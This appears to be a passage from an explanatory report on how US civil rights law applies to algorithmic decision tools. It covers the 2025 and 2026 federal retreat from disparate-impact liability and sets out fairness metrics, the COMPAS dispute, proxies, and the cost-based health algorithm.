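The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found that when the system predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. The Markup's *Stitching Your Own Safety Net* (2023) gives this figure for students of all races. Like the 93% figure for Michigan's fraud software, it is the share of flags that were wrong. The score could still have been useful. If 10% of all students failed to graduate on time and 26% of flagged students did, a flag would indicate more than twice the average risk.

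The Wisconsin system's false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students, according to *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*, the campaign group Privacy International's summary of an investigation by The Markup. Differences in graduation rates may explain part of these gaps, but the system also used race itself as a predictor of risk.

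The summary also mentions a forthcoming study from the University of California, Berkeley, which found no improvement for the students labelled high risk. Perdomo and colleagues' published evaluation was slightly more favourable. Using nearly ten years of state data, they found that DEWS ranked students accurately by risk and might have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but could not rule out that it had no effect. One likely reason for the lack of a clear effect is that the state did not tell schools how to respond to a score. Nobody systematically recorded what help the students received either.

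Without this record, it is hard to tell whom the use of race harmed. A Black student could object to a red label that a white student with the same grades and attendance would not have received. If red labels led to tutoring, the white student could object to not receiving it. Both would be alleging disparate treatment, and the department's wish to help would not defeat either claim. Its use of race would have to survive strict scrutiny. Without evidence that the scores led to effective help, or that race made the help more effective, the department would probably lose.

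Removing race from the model would end the explicit difference in treatment, but family income and disciplinary records also differ by race, so much of the disparity might remain. A student could then complain only about the system's effects. *Sandoval* would bar her from suing over them under Title VI, and the Education Department has not pursued such complaints since July 2026. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (2023), Markup journalist García Mathewson reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, used Wisconsin as an example of how civil rights laws were failing to protect students.

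Perdomo and colleagues' work also suggests a less discriminatory alternative. They argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts with poor results, without scoring individuals. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a student who had attended schools on the north side of Milwaukee similarly suggested using the data to improve "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling the children who live there.

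### The repeal of the Title VI rules

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed the Attorney General to start repealing or amending the parts of every agency's Title VI rules that allowed such liability. It also revoked the 1966 and 1973 presidential approvals that supported the Justice Department's own rules.

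The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules on 10 December 2025. The main provision had prohibited recipients of federal money from using "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect, a phrase broad enough to cover a police department's software. The department argued that the old rules contradicted Title VI and encouraged recipients to make decisions by race. It also listed "conducting an impact analysis" among the costs of the old rules, treating bias evaluation partly as a burden that repeal would remove.

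Other departments followed in 2026. The Department of Labor, which funds state unemployment agencies, changed its rules effective 2 July. The Education Department and the Department of Health and Human Services acted later that month, and the Department of Transportation adopted a rule matching the Justice Department's. Together these departments fund many of the police forces, schools, hospitals and transit agencies that use AI.

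The Education Department put its rule into force without public comment. It said the old standard had pushed schools into racial balancing. Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned the change, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law predicted that districts would be more likely to keep harmful policies if they knew the department would not investigate. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether states investigate instead.

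### The Justice Department's opinion on Title VII

The administration could repeal the Title VI provisions because agencies had written them. It cannot do the same to Title VII, because Congress wrote the three steps into the statute in 1991. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) instead asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether its interpretation of those steps was constitutional. In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it was not, because it pressures employers to make race-based decisions, a concern that Justice Scalia had raised in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It argued that disparate impact should serve only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and it set out three corrections:

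- **Justification:** An employer need only show that a practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid purpose. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job related.
- **Causation:** The person suing must show that the specific practice caused the disparity, and must allege facts to support this from the start of the case.
- **Alternatives:** The person suing must prove that an available alternative would cause less disparity and be equally effective, taking account of cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer keeps its practice.

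These corrections would greatly help the county in the dispatcher example. It could defend the deduction by arguing that a steady work history plausibly indicates reliability, without testing whether it does. The rejected applicant would have to identify the deduction as the cause in her first court filing, usually before she had a right to examine the software. She would lose if experts reasonably disagreed about whether the call-handling test worked equally well.

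The proposed standard of justification is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power had a plausible reason for its intelligence test, which it thought would improve its workforce, but the Court required evidence that the test was related to the jobs. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is true, but the Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent and still ruled against it. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it also stated that it meant to codify the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and later cases before *Wards Cove*.

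A group of former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports their argument that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination. Since 1964 it has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. The group warned that the opinion would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair and member of the group, developed the point in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argued that the law gives employers a reason to find out whether a tool measures what the job requires, which would benefit both employers and applicants.

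The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Its best support is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed a voting rights law that Congress had written to cover discriminatory results. Liability under that law now requires a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Burrows objects that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district, which is very different from a race-neutral employment law. The Court could still extend the reasoning in *Callais* to Title VII, but *Griggs* and the 1991 amendments remain the law until it does.

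### The EEOC's retreat and the 1978 guidelines

The EEOC used to bring disparate impact cases. In 2021, for example, it won relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test, although the company had no evidence that the test was job-related. Its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes disparate treatment instead, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*. In a letter to the agency's chair, the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott described this as a decision to stop enforcing the ban on disparate impact.

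In June 2026 the EEOC also voted to rescind its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants with arrest or conviction records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). An applicant who challenges a blanket exclusion of people with records can no longer cite current federal guidance on when such a rule has a disparate impact.

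The 1978 Uniform Guidelines were probably still in force at the EEOC in early December 2026, but other agencies had already dropped them. The Guidelines treat a selection procedure with a disparate impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, and they include the "four-fifths" rule of thumb for spotting a disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel objected to the burden that validation places on employers, counting 34 essential items of documentation for studies that compare scores with job performance.

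The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its rules after the opinion. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use selection procedures that are job related and professionally developed. HR Daily Advisor reports that the Labor Department removed its copy of the guidelines, which applied to federal contractors, effective 26 October.

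The EEOC's copy matters more to states and cities as employers. The agency planned to issue a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review.

Employers would still have to justify a test after rescission, but they would lose the accepted method of doing so. Courts might keep applying the same principles, because they reflect decades of research and case law. A city that threw away its validation records could lack the evidence to defend its hiring software.

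### Which claims remain

The federal changes did not alter the text of Title VI or Title VII. People can still sue a public institution for intentional discrimination under either statute, and for disparate impact under Title VII. Within the federal government, only the Justice Department can sue states and cities under Title VII, and it has now adopted the narrower interpretation. Rejected applicants will therefore have to bring most new disparate impact cases against public employers on their own, which is expensive when the evidence is in a vendor's software.

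On 7 December 2026 the EEOC finalised a rule that it will no longer hear class claims from federal employees, NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports. Employees must now take these claims to federal court. This is a further obstacle for those alleging disparate impact, which class claims suit well because the same practice affects many people.

The rules differ for age and disability. The Office of Legal Counsel did not extend its argument to age discrimination, for which the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact claims since 2005. However, two federal appeals courts have held that only existing employees can bring these claims, so older applicants in those regions may be unable to bring one against a hiring screen that disadvantages them. Under disability law, an institution may have to make reasonable modifications even if it never meant to exclude anyone, but courts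 disagree about how far that law covers disparate impact.

In multistate guidance issued in September 2026 and published by the Massachusetts Attorney General, fourteen attorneys general described disparate impact as a "longstanding, constitutional tool". Like the Office of Legal Counsel, they regard it as a way to expose hidden intent, but they maintain that it also covers unjustified harm that nobody intended. They encourage institutions to collect data to check that their practices are fair, whereas the Justice Department counted such analysis as a cost. The guidance creates no new duties. Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, which includes Allegheny County, did not join it.

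State protections vary, and Illinois offers some of the clearest. Its Civil Rights Act of 2003 prohibits state and local government from using "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect by race, colour, national origin or gender, and it allows individuals to sue. The Justice Department deleted almost the same words in 2025. A student in Chicago could therefore sue over the unintended racial effects of a dropout score, while a student in another state might have no law to rely on.

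| Law and setting | Intentional discrimination | Disparate impact | Who can bring an open claim against a public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause, all public bodies | Open | Not available | People affected |
| Title VI, federally funded programmes | Open | Closed to individuals since 2001; closed at the departments that repealed their rules | People affected and funding agencies, for intent only |
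| Title VII, state and local jobs | Open | Open | Applicants and employees; the Justice Department, which now interprets impact narrowly |
| Title VII, federal jobs | Open | Open | Applicants and employees, with class claims only in court |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Open | Open to employees; two appeals courts exclude applicants | Applicants and employees, though damages suits against states face limits |
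| Disability laws, public services | Open | Partly open; courts disagree | Disabled people affected; federal agencies |
| Fair Housing Act | Open | Open | Tenants, buyers and others harmed |
| State civil rights laws | Usually open | Varies; open in Illinois | People affected, state agencies or both, depending on the state |

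## Comparing selection rates and error rates between groups

A disparate impact claim begins with a measured difference between groups, but different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. For example, a tool's flags can be correct equally often in two groups even though it flags innocent members of one group twice as often as innocent members of the other. Researchers have proved that such conflicts are usually unavoidable, so an evaluator has to decide which measure fits the harm and the law in question.

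### A benefits office

Suppose a state benefits office uses software to flag claims that may be improper. Group A has 8,000 claimants, 400 of whom have made improper claims. Group B has 2,000 claimants, 200 of whom have. In each group, the tool catches 60% of the improper claims, and half of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 480 people in group A, 240 of them wrongly, and 240 people in group B, 120 of them wrongly.

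| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Improper claims ÷ all claims | 400 ÷ 8,000 = 5% | 200 ÷ 2,000 = 10% |
| Selection rate (here, the flag rate) | Flagged claims ÷ all claims | 480 ÷ 8,000 = 6% | 240 ÷ 2,000 = 12% |
| False positive rate | Proper claims flagged ÷ all proper claims | 240 ÷ 7,600 = 3.2% | 120 ÷ 1,800 = 6.7% |
| False negative rate | Improper claims missed ÷ all improper claims | 160 ÷ 400 = 40% | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% |
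| Precision | Improper claims flagged ÷ all flagged claims | 240 ÷ 480 = 50% | 120 ÷ 240 = 50% |

An honest claimant in group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an honest claimant in group A. The office's investigators would not see this difference, because half of the files they open from each group contain an improper claim.

Calibration applies to the score behind the flag. A calibrated score of 40% means that 40% of the people who receive it have made improper claims, whichever group they belong to. Calibration does not guarantee equal precision, because scores above the threshold can be distributed differently in each group. Suppose the office flags everyone who scores above 30%. If everyone flagged in group A scores 40%, then 40% of those flags are right. If half the people flagged in group B score 40% and half score 80%, then 60% of those flags are right.

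### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. In the earlier example of emergency dispatchers, the county's software selected 40% of women and 60% of men, so the impact ratio for women was 0.67.

The Uniform Guidelines (EEOC, 2024), which the EEOC was preparing to rescind in late 2026, contain a rule of thumb for interpreting this ratio. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact", but not a higher one. A ratio above 0.8 can still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it comes from small numbers, or if a recruitment drive attracted an unusual mix of applicants. If an employer keeps no records, agencies may infer an adverse impact when the group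 is also underrepresented in the job.

The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group. They do not apply to age or disability discrimination, so they contain no equivalent rule for either. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the law on adverse impact may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

The rule was designed for hiring and promotion, where selection is a benefit. A fraud flag is a burden, so the ratio depends on whether the office counts the people flagged or the people not flagged. The tool flags 6% of group A and 12% of group B, and dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.5. The shares not flagged are 94% and 88%, which give a ratio of 0.94 and pass easily. When most people escape a burden, the ratio of the shares who escape it is nearly always close to 1. The office could flag nobody in group A and 20% of group B without the ratio falling below 0.8. Comparing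 flag rates is therefore more informative when the burden is rare.

This problem arose in a lawsuit over the Boston police department's drug tests, which used hair samples. Black officers who had lost their jobs argued that the tests had a disparate impact, but nearly everyone of either race passed. The trial judge compared passing rates and found that the Black rate was at least 97% of the white rate, according to Califano and Kappelman (2012). He refused to rely on failure rates and ruled for the city. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, held that the officers had shown a disparate impact. Courthouse News reported the court's hypothetical of a city with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers. The city could dismiss 90 Black officers and no white ones without violating the four-fifths rule, because 82% of the Black officers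 would remain.

Counting only the final outcome can also hide a disparity. Under the guidelines, if a whole hiring process has no adverse impact, agencies usually do not expect the employer to evaluate each step. The Supreme Court was stricter in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had used a written exam for promotions, which 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates, but the Court ruled that this did not defeat the claims of Black candidates whom the exam had eliminated. A city that uses software to screen applicants before human interviews should therefore test the software's selections separately.

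### Why the false positive rates differ

The gap in false positive rates at the benefits office follows from the base rates. For a group of *N* people, let *p* be the base rate, PPV the tool's precision (positive predictive value), FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate.

- The tool rightly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) people.
- It wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR people.
- For every right flag, it produces (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.

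Multiplying the number of right flags by the number of wrong flags per right one must give the number of wrong flags. Solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

At the benefits office, precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, so the last two terms are always 1 and 0.6. The first term is 0.05/0.95 for group A and 0.10/0.90 for group B. The false positive rates are therefore 3.2% and 6.7%.

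The office could equalise these false positive rates, but only by changing something else. If it kept precision at 50%, it could lower group B's rate to 3.2% only by catching 28% of the group's improper claims instead of 60%. It could also raise group A's rate by flagging another 267 honest people there, which would help nobody. It would be better to get more accurate information about group B. If the tool still caught 60% of improper claims but about 68% of its flags in group B were right, the false positive rates would match, although precision would then differ between the groups.

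### The impossibility results

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to prove that if two groups have different base rates and a tool has equal precision in both at a given threshold, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same across the groups. The only exceptions are when every flag is right or the tool catches nobody.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, without choosing a threshold. They considered three conditions:

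- **Calibration within groups:** Among people in each group who receive a given score, the share with the outcome equals that score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. This is because calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome. For example, 100 people who each score 10% should include ten people with the outcome. If *p* is the group's base rate, *x* is the average score of people without the outcome, and *y* is the average score of people with it, then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, so *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, then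 *y* must be 1 and *x* must be 0, which is perfect prediction.

Suppose the benefits office's scores were calibrated and people with improper claims averaged 50% in both groups. People with proper claims would then have to average 2.6% in group A and 5.6% in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. This holds however the scores are assigned, so replacing the software with caseworkers would not remove the conflict between the conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up.

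Neither result means that every disparity is justified. An evaluator can use Chouldechova's equation to calculate how large a gap the base rates explain. If only 40% of the flags in group B were right, its false positive rate would be 10% instead of 6.7%, and the extra 3.3 percentage points would come from the tool's worse performance for that group.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), risk-scoring software sold by Northpointe. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. The software scores defendants from 1 to 10, based partly on a questionnaire.

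ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation tested the algorithm in 2016. Its reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, then matched them with court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
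|---|---|---|
| Number in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher-risk. Northpointe replied that the score was equally predictive for both races, and called the gap "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different score distributions. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and had similar precision for both groups at the disputed thresholds. Because the groups had different rearrest rates, a score with similar precision for both had to produce unequal error rates.

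The two sides' main figures were therefore compatible. Precision matters to a judge who wants to know what a higher-risk rating means, while the false positive rate matters to a defendant who will not reoffend. ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who similarly distinguished the sentencer's perspective from the defendant's.

ProPublica's reply to Northpointe also made two weaker arguments. It objected that COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants as higher risk when only 51% were arrested again, while the figures for white defendants were 35% and 39%. But the number of people rated higher risk depends on the threshold, and even a calibrated score can put more people above it than are later arrested again. The reply also described the 45% false positive rate as the share of Black defendants rated higher risk whom the tool had misclassified. This used the wrong denominator and reversed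 the direction of the disparity, since by ProPublica's own counts that share was 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants.

The threshold also affects the size of the gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The difference shrank from about 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio rose from about two to about three. An evaluator can therefore make the stricter threshold look better or worse by reporting only one of these comparisons.

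Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates could affect sentences. In her simplest model, everyone rated high risk receives the maximum sentence and everyone else receives the minimum. The average racial gap in sentences among people who do not reoffend is then the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the maximum were twelve months and the minimum were zero, the Broward rates would mean that Black defendants who were not arrested again received sentences about 2.6 months longer, on average, than white defendants who were not arrested again.

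Criminal history and age explained only part of the gap. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The remaining gap does not prove that COMPAS used race, because the adjustment left out other information that could affect the score.

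A disparity by sex received less attention. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with that rating. The same label therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's, a calibration problem that different base rates do not justify. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Using a separate test would address the calibration problem by treating men and women differently, which raises a legal question.

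### Whether to trust the base rate

Every error rate in the COMPAS dispute depends on arrest records, which are an imperfect measure of offending. Citing FBI figures, Chouldechova noted that police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending had probably reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders in one group more often, this can create or exaggerate a difference in recorded base rates. An evaluation that uses the same records cannot detect this, and a model trained on them has a faulty target variable.

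The benefits office could have the same problem. Suppose it had checked group A less carefully and overlooked 100 improper claims there, 60 of which the tool had flagged. Then 300 of the 480 flags in group A would be correct, so the true precision would be 62.5% instead of the recorded 50%, and the true false positive rate would be 2.4% instead of 3.2%. The office's records would show equal precision in both groups, although the tool was less precise for group B.

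Many offices also investigate only the people their software flags, so they can measure precision but not how many improper claims the tool missed. To estimate the false negative rate, an office would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. If it checked 500 from each group, it would expect to find about 11 improper claims in group A and 23 in group B, so even this expensive check would give only a rough estimate.

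Mistakes in assembling the data can also distort the base rate. ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two years, but kept some whom police had arrested again. Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this error raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it substantially changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. However, no correction to the dataset can reveal offences that never led to an arrest.

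### Chance, small groups and combined groups

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no underlying difference. A common version divides the gap between two selection rates by the standard deviation expected from chance:

*z* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/√[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the groups' selection rates, *r* is the rate for everyone combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. Courts often look for a gap of more than two or three standard deviations. If there were no real difference, a gap of two or more standard deviations would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

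The gap in flag rates at the benefits office is 9.3 standard deviations. Unlike the impact ratio, this result is the same whether the office counts people flagged or people not flagged. A smaller office that flagged 12 of 200 people in group A and 6 of 50 in group B would have the same flag rates, but its gap would be only about 1.5 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size unless the evaluator applies its exceptions. If an employer tossed a fair coin to decide whether to select each of ten men and ten women, the lower selection rate would be less than four-fifths of the higher one more than half the time. In very large samples, a trivial gap can be statistically significant. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.8% differ by almost three standard deviations, but the impact ratio is 0.996.

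The gap in the Boston case was about seven standard deviations, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Jones v. City of Boston*. The city argued that the officers also had to show practical significance, or that the gap was large enough to matter, but the appeals court refused to add this requirement. Maatman and Riley (2014) report two of its reasons: small impacts usually reach statistical significance only in large samples, and an employer can still defend a practice as job related. The first reason is less reassuring for software that screens hundreds of thousands of people, because even small gaps can be statistically significant in samples that large.

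A test with too little data can miss a real difference between groups, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that a tool is fair. Even the 100 people per group that Virginia's guidebook recommends can be too few. If a tool truly selected 50% of one group and 40% of another, a test of that size would find a significant difference only about three times in ten.

Error rates require still more data, because each is calculated from only part of a group. Group B has 2,000 claimants, but its false negative rate is calculated from only the 200 with improper claims, so the 40% estimate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction. For a subgroup a tenth as large, such as older women in group B, the estimate would use about 20 people and be uncertain by roughly 21 points.

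Testing combined groups also increases the number of tests. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If an evaluator tested each at the usual 5 percent significance level, about two would show a significant disparity by chance even if the tool treated everyone alike. A stricter threshold reduces these false positives but makes real disparities harder to detect.

Ferrara (2026) argues in the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that comparing a single number with a fixed limit causes false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. For large groups, Ferrara proposes a test that compares the gap with its estimated chance variation. For small groups, Ferrara proposes Bayesian inference, which estimates how plausible different sizes of disparity are. The thesis also calculates the smallest disparity that a test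 could detect in a group of a given size. If an agency published this figure, readers could tell whether "no disparity found" meant that the groups had similar results or that there were too few cases to tell. The Uniform Guidelines offer the simpler remedy, when numbers are small, of considering results from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

### Which measure answers which legal question

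American discrimination law developed around selection rates, and the main federal civil rights statutes set no maximum false positive rate. Error rates can still help show whether a practice is justified or whether a better one exists.

| Legal question | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Does a hiring practice disadvantage a group under Title VII? | Selection rates, the impact ratio and a significance test |
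| Is the practice job related? | Whether scores predict job performance, including calibration in each group |
| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | Selection rates under both practices, alongside how well each serves the employer's purpose |
| Did officials intentionally treat groups differently? | Inputs, thresholds and officials' reasons, with group disparities as indirect evidence |
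| Did an agency accuse people without fair procedures? | Notice and hearings, with precision and the number of false positives showing the risk of error |
| Does a hospital's triage tool put a group at risk under Section 1557? | False negative rates if the tool misses patients who need urgent care |

A disparity in selection rates still counts at the first step of a Title VII case when base rates differ between groups, but the difference in base rates may help the employer at the second step. If a hiring score is calibrated and predicts good work, a group's lower selection rate may reflect a real difference in measured performance. The employer would still have to show that the measure of performance was sound.

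The harm also depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a fraud accusation, the tool directly harms people it flags by mistake (false positives). If it leads to extra tutoring or urgent medical care, people the tool should have flagged but didn't (false negatives) miss out on that help. A disabled person who asks for a reasonable modification may not need a comparison between groups, because the claim can be about what that person needs to use the service.

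If groups A and B were racial groups, the benefits office's flag rates would probably not be enough to win a federal claim, because outside employment cases, claimants would have to prove intent. In Illinois, they could use the same figures to begin a disparate impact case under state law.

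## Proxies and biased training targets

Deleting race from a model's inputs does not remove racial differences from its results. Other inputs may carry information about race, and the records that developers use for training may already reflect unequal treatment. An evaluator needs to distinguish four faults, because each calls for a different test:

- A proxy is an input that is not a protected characteristic but carries information about one, as a ZIP code often does about race.
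- A target variable can mismeasure what the institution cares about, for example when a hospital predicts spending instead of illness.
- Training data can be unrepresentative, because an institution's records cover some groups more fully than others.
- Feedback occurs when a tool's past decisions determine which records it receives next.

### How a ZIP code can stand in for race

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white claimants, who make improper claims at the same rate. But its caseworkers have marked 20% of the Black claimants and 10% of the white claimants as suspicious, and these rates are the same in every ZIP code. The office trains a model to predict these marks. It deletes race and keeps ZIP code as the only input.

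| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Black claimants | 800 | 200 |
| White claimants | 200 | 800 |
| Claimants with a caseworker's mark | 180 (18%) | 120 (12%) |

The model gives everyone in North a score of 18% and everyone in South a score of 12%. Black claimants therefore average 16.8% and white claimants 13.2%, so deleting race has narrowed the gap from 10 percentage points to 3.6. But if the office investigates everyone who scores above 15%, it investigates 80% of the Black claimants and 20% of the white ones, a gap of 60 percentage points, which is six times the gap the caseworkers produced.

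Adding inputs can restore more of the original gap in scores. If surname, language and choice of clinic together identified race perfectly, the average scores would return to 20% and 10%. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes that an address often predicts race fairly accurately, and that a person's choice of words may reveal their gender.

To detect proxies, an evaluator can train a second model to predict race from the inputs. In this example, ZIP code alone would correctly predict race for 80% of claimants, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that information about race is available, but not that the scoring model uses it. Ferrara instead proposes predicting group membership from explanations of a model's decisions, which show how much each input raised or lowered a person's score. This can reveal unequal treatment even when opposite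 effects cancel out, leaving both groups with the same selection rate. However, a sound medical model could fail the test because one group has more diabetes.

Another of Ferrara's tests checks whether group membership still predicts how people rank after accounting for the inputs relevant to the task. The evaluator must first decide which inputs are relevant, and the test doesn't detect bias in those inputs.

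### When a correlated input is legitimate

Many useful inputs correlate with race, so correlation alone is a poor reason to reject one. Better tests are whether the input still predicts the outcome among people of the same race, and whether it means the same thing in each group.

The ZIP code in the example predicts nothing among people of the same race, because caseworkers marked 20% of Black claimants and 10% of white claimants in both areas. All of its predictive power comes from race. The same ZIP code would be a legitimate input to a model of ambulance journey times, because distance from the station affects everyone who lives there.

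Prior arrests may predict future arrests within every racial group and still be evidence of different behaviour in each. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, two people who behave identically can have different records. Kusner and Loftus (2020) write in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that previous offences can reflect biased policing, but most data have some bias, so an agency that removed all biased data could have nothing left. One compromise would be to treat arrests differently according to how they came about, because an arrest after a victim reported a robbery is probably better evidence of conduct than an arrest for drugs found in a street search.

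Illness is the easiest input to justify, at least in a triage model. In one large set of hospital records, uncomplicated diabetes appeared in 22% of Black patients' yearly records and 8% of white patients'. A model that used diabetes would tend to give Black patients higher scores, and removing diabetes from the model could deny them care they need. A diagnosis is still an imperfect measure of illness, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have diabetes that nobody has recorded.

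In a claim of intentional discrimination, courts applying *Feeney* would ask whether an official chose to use ZIP codes at least partly to sort people by race.

### The health score that predicted cost

A model can use legitimate inputs to predict the wrong thing. The best-documented example is a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

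Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and target variable, and to data on what later happened to the patients. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

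At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost without using race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An evaluator who checked calibration against cost would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how sick they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap in spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and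 differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

The researchers then simulated selection without the disparity by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper's abstract calls this a rise in "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which readers could mistake for the share of all Black patients who received help.

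The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target variable. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
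| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

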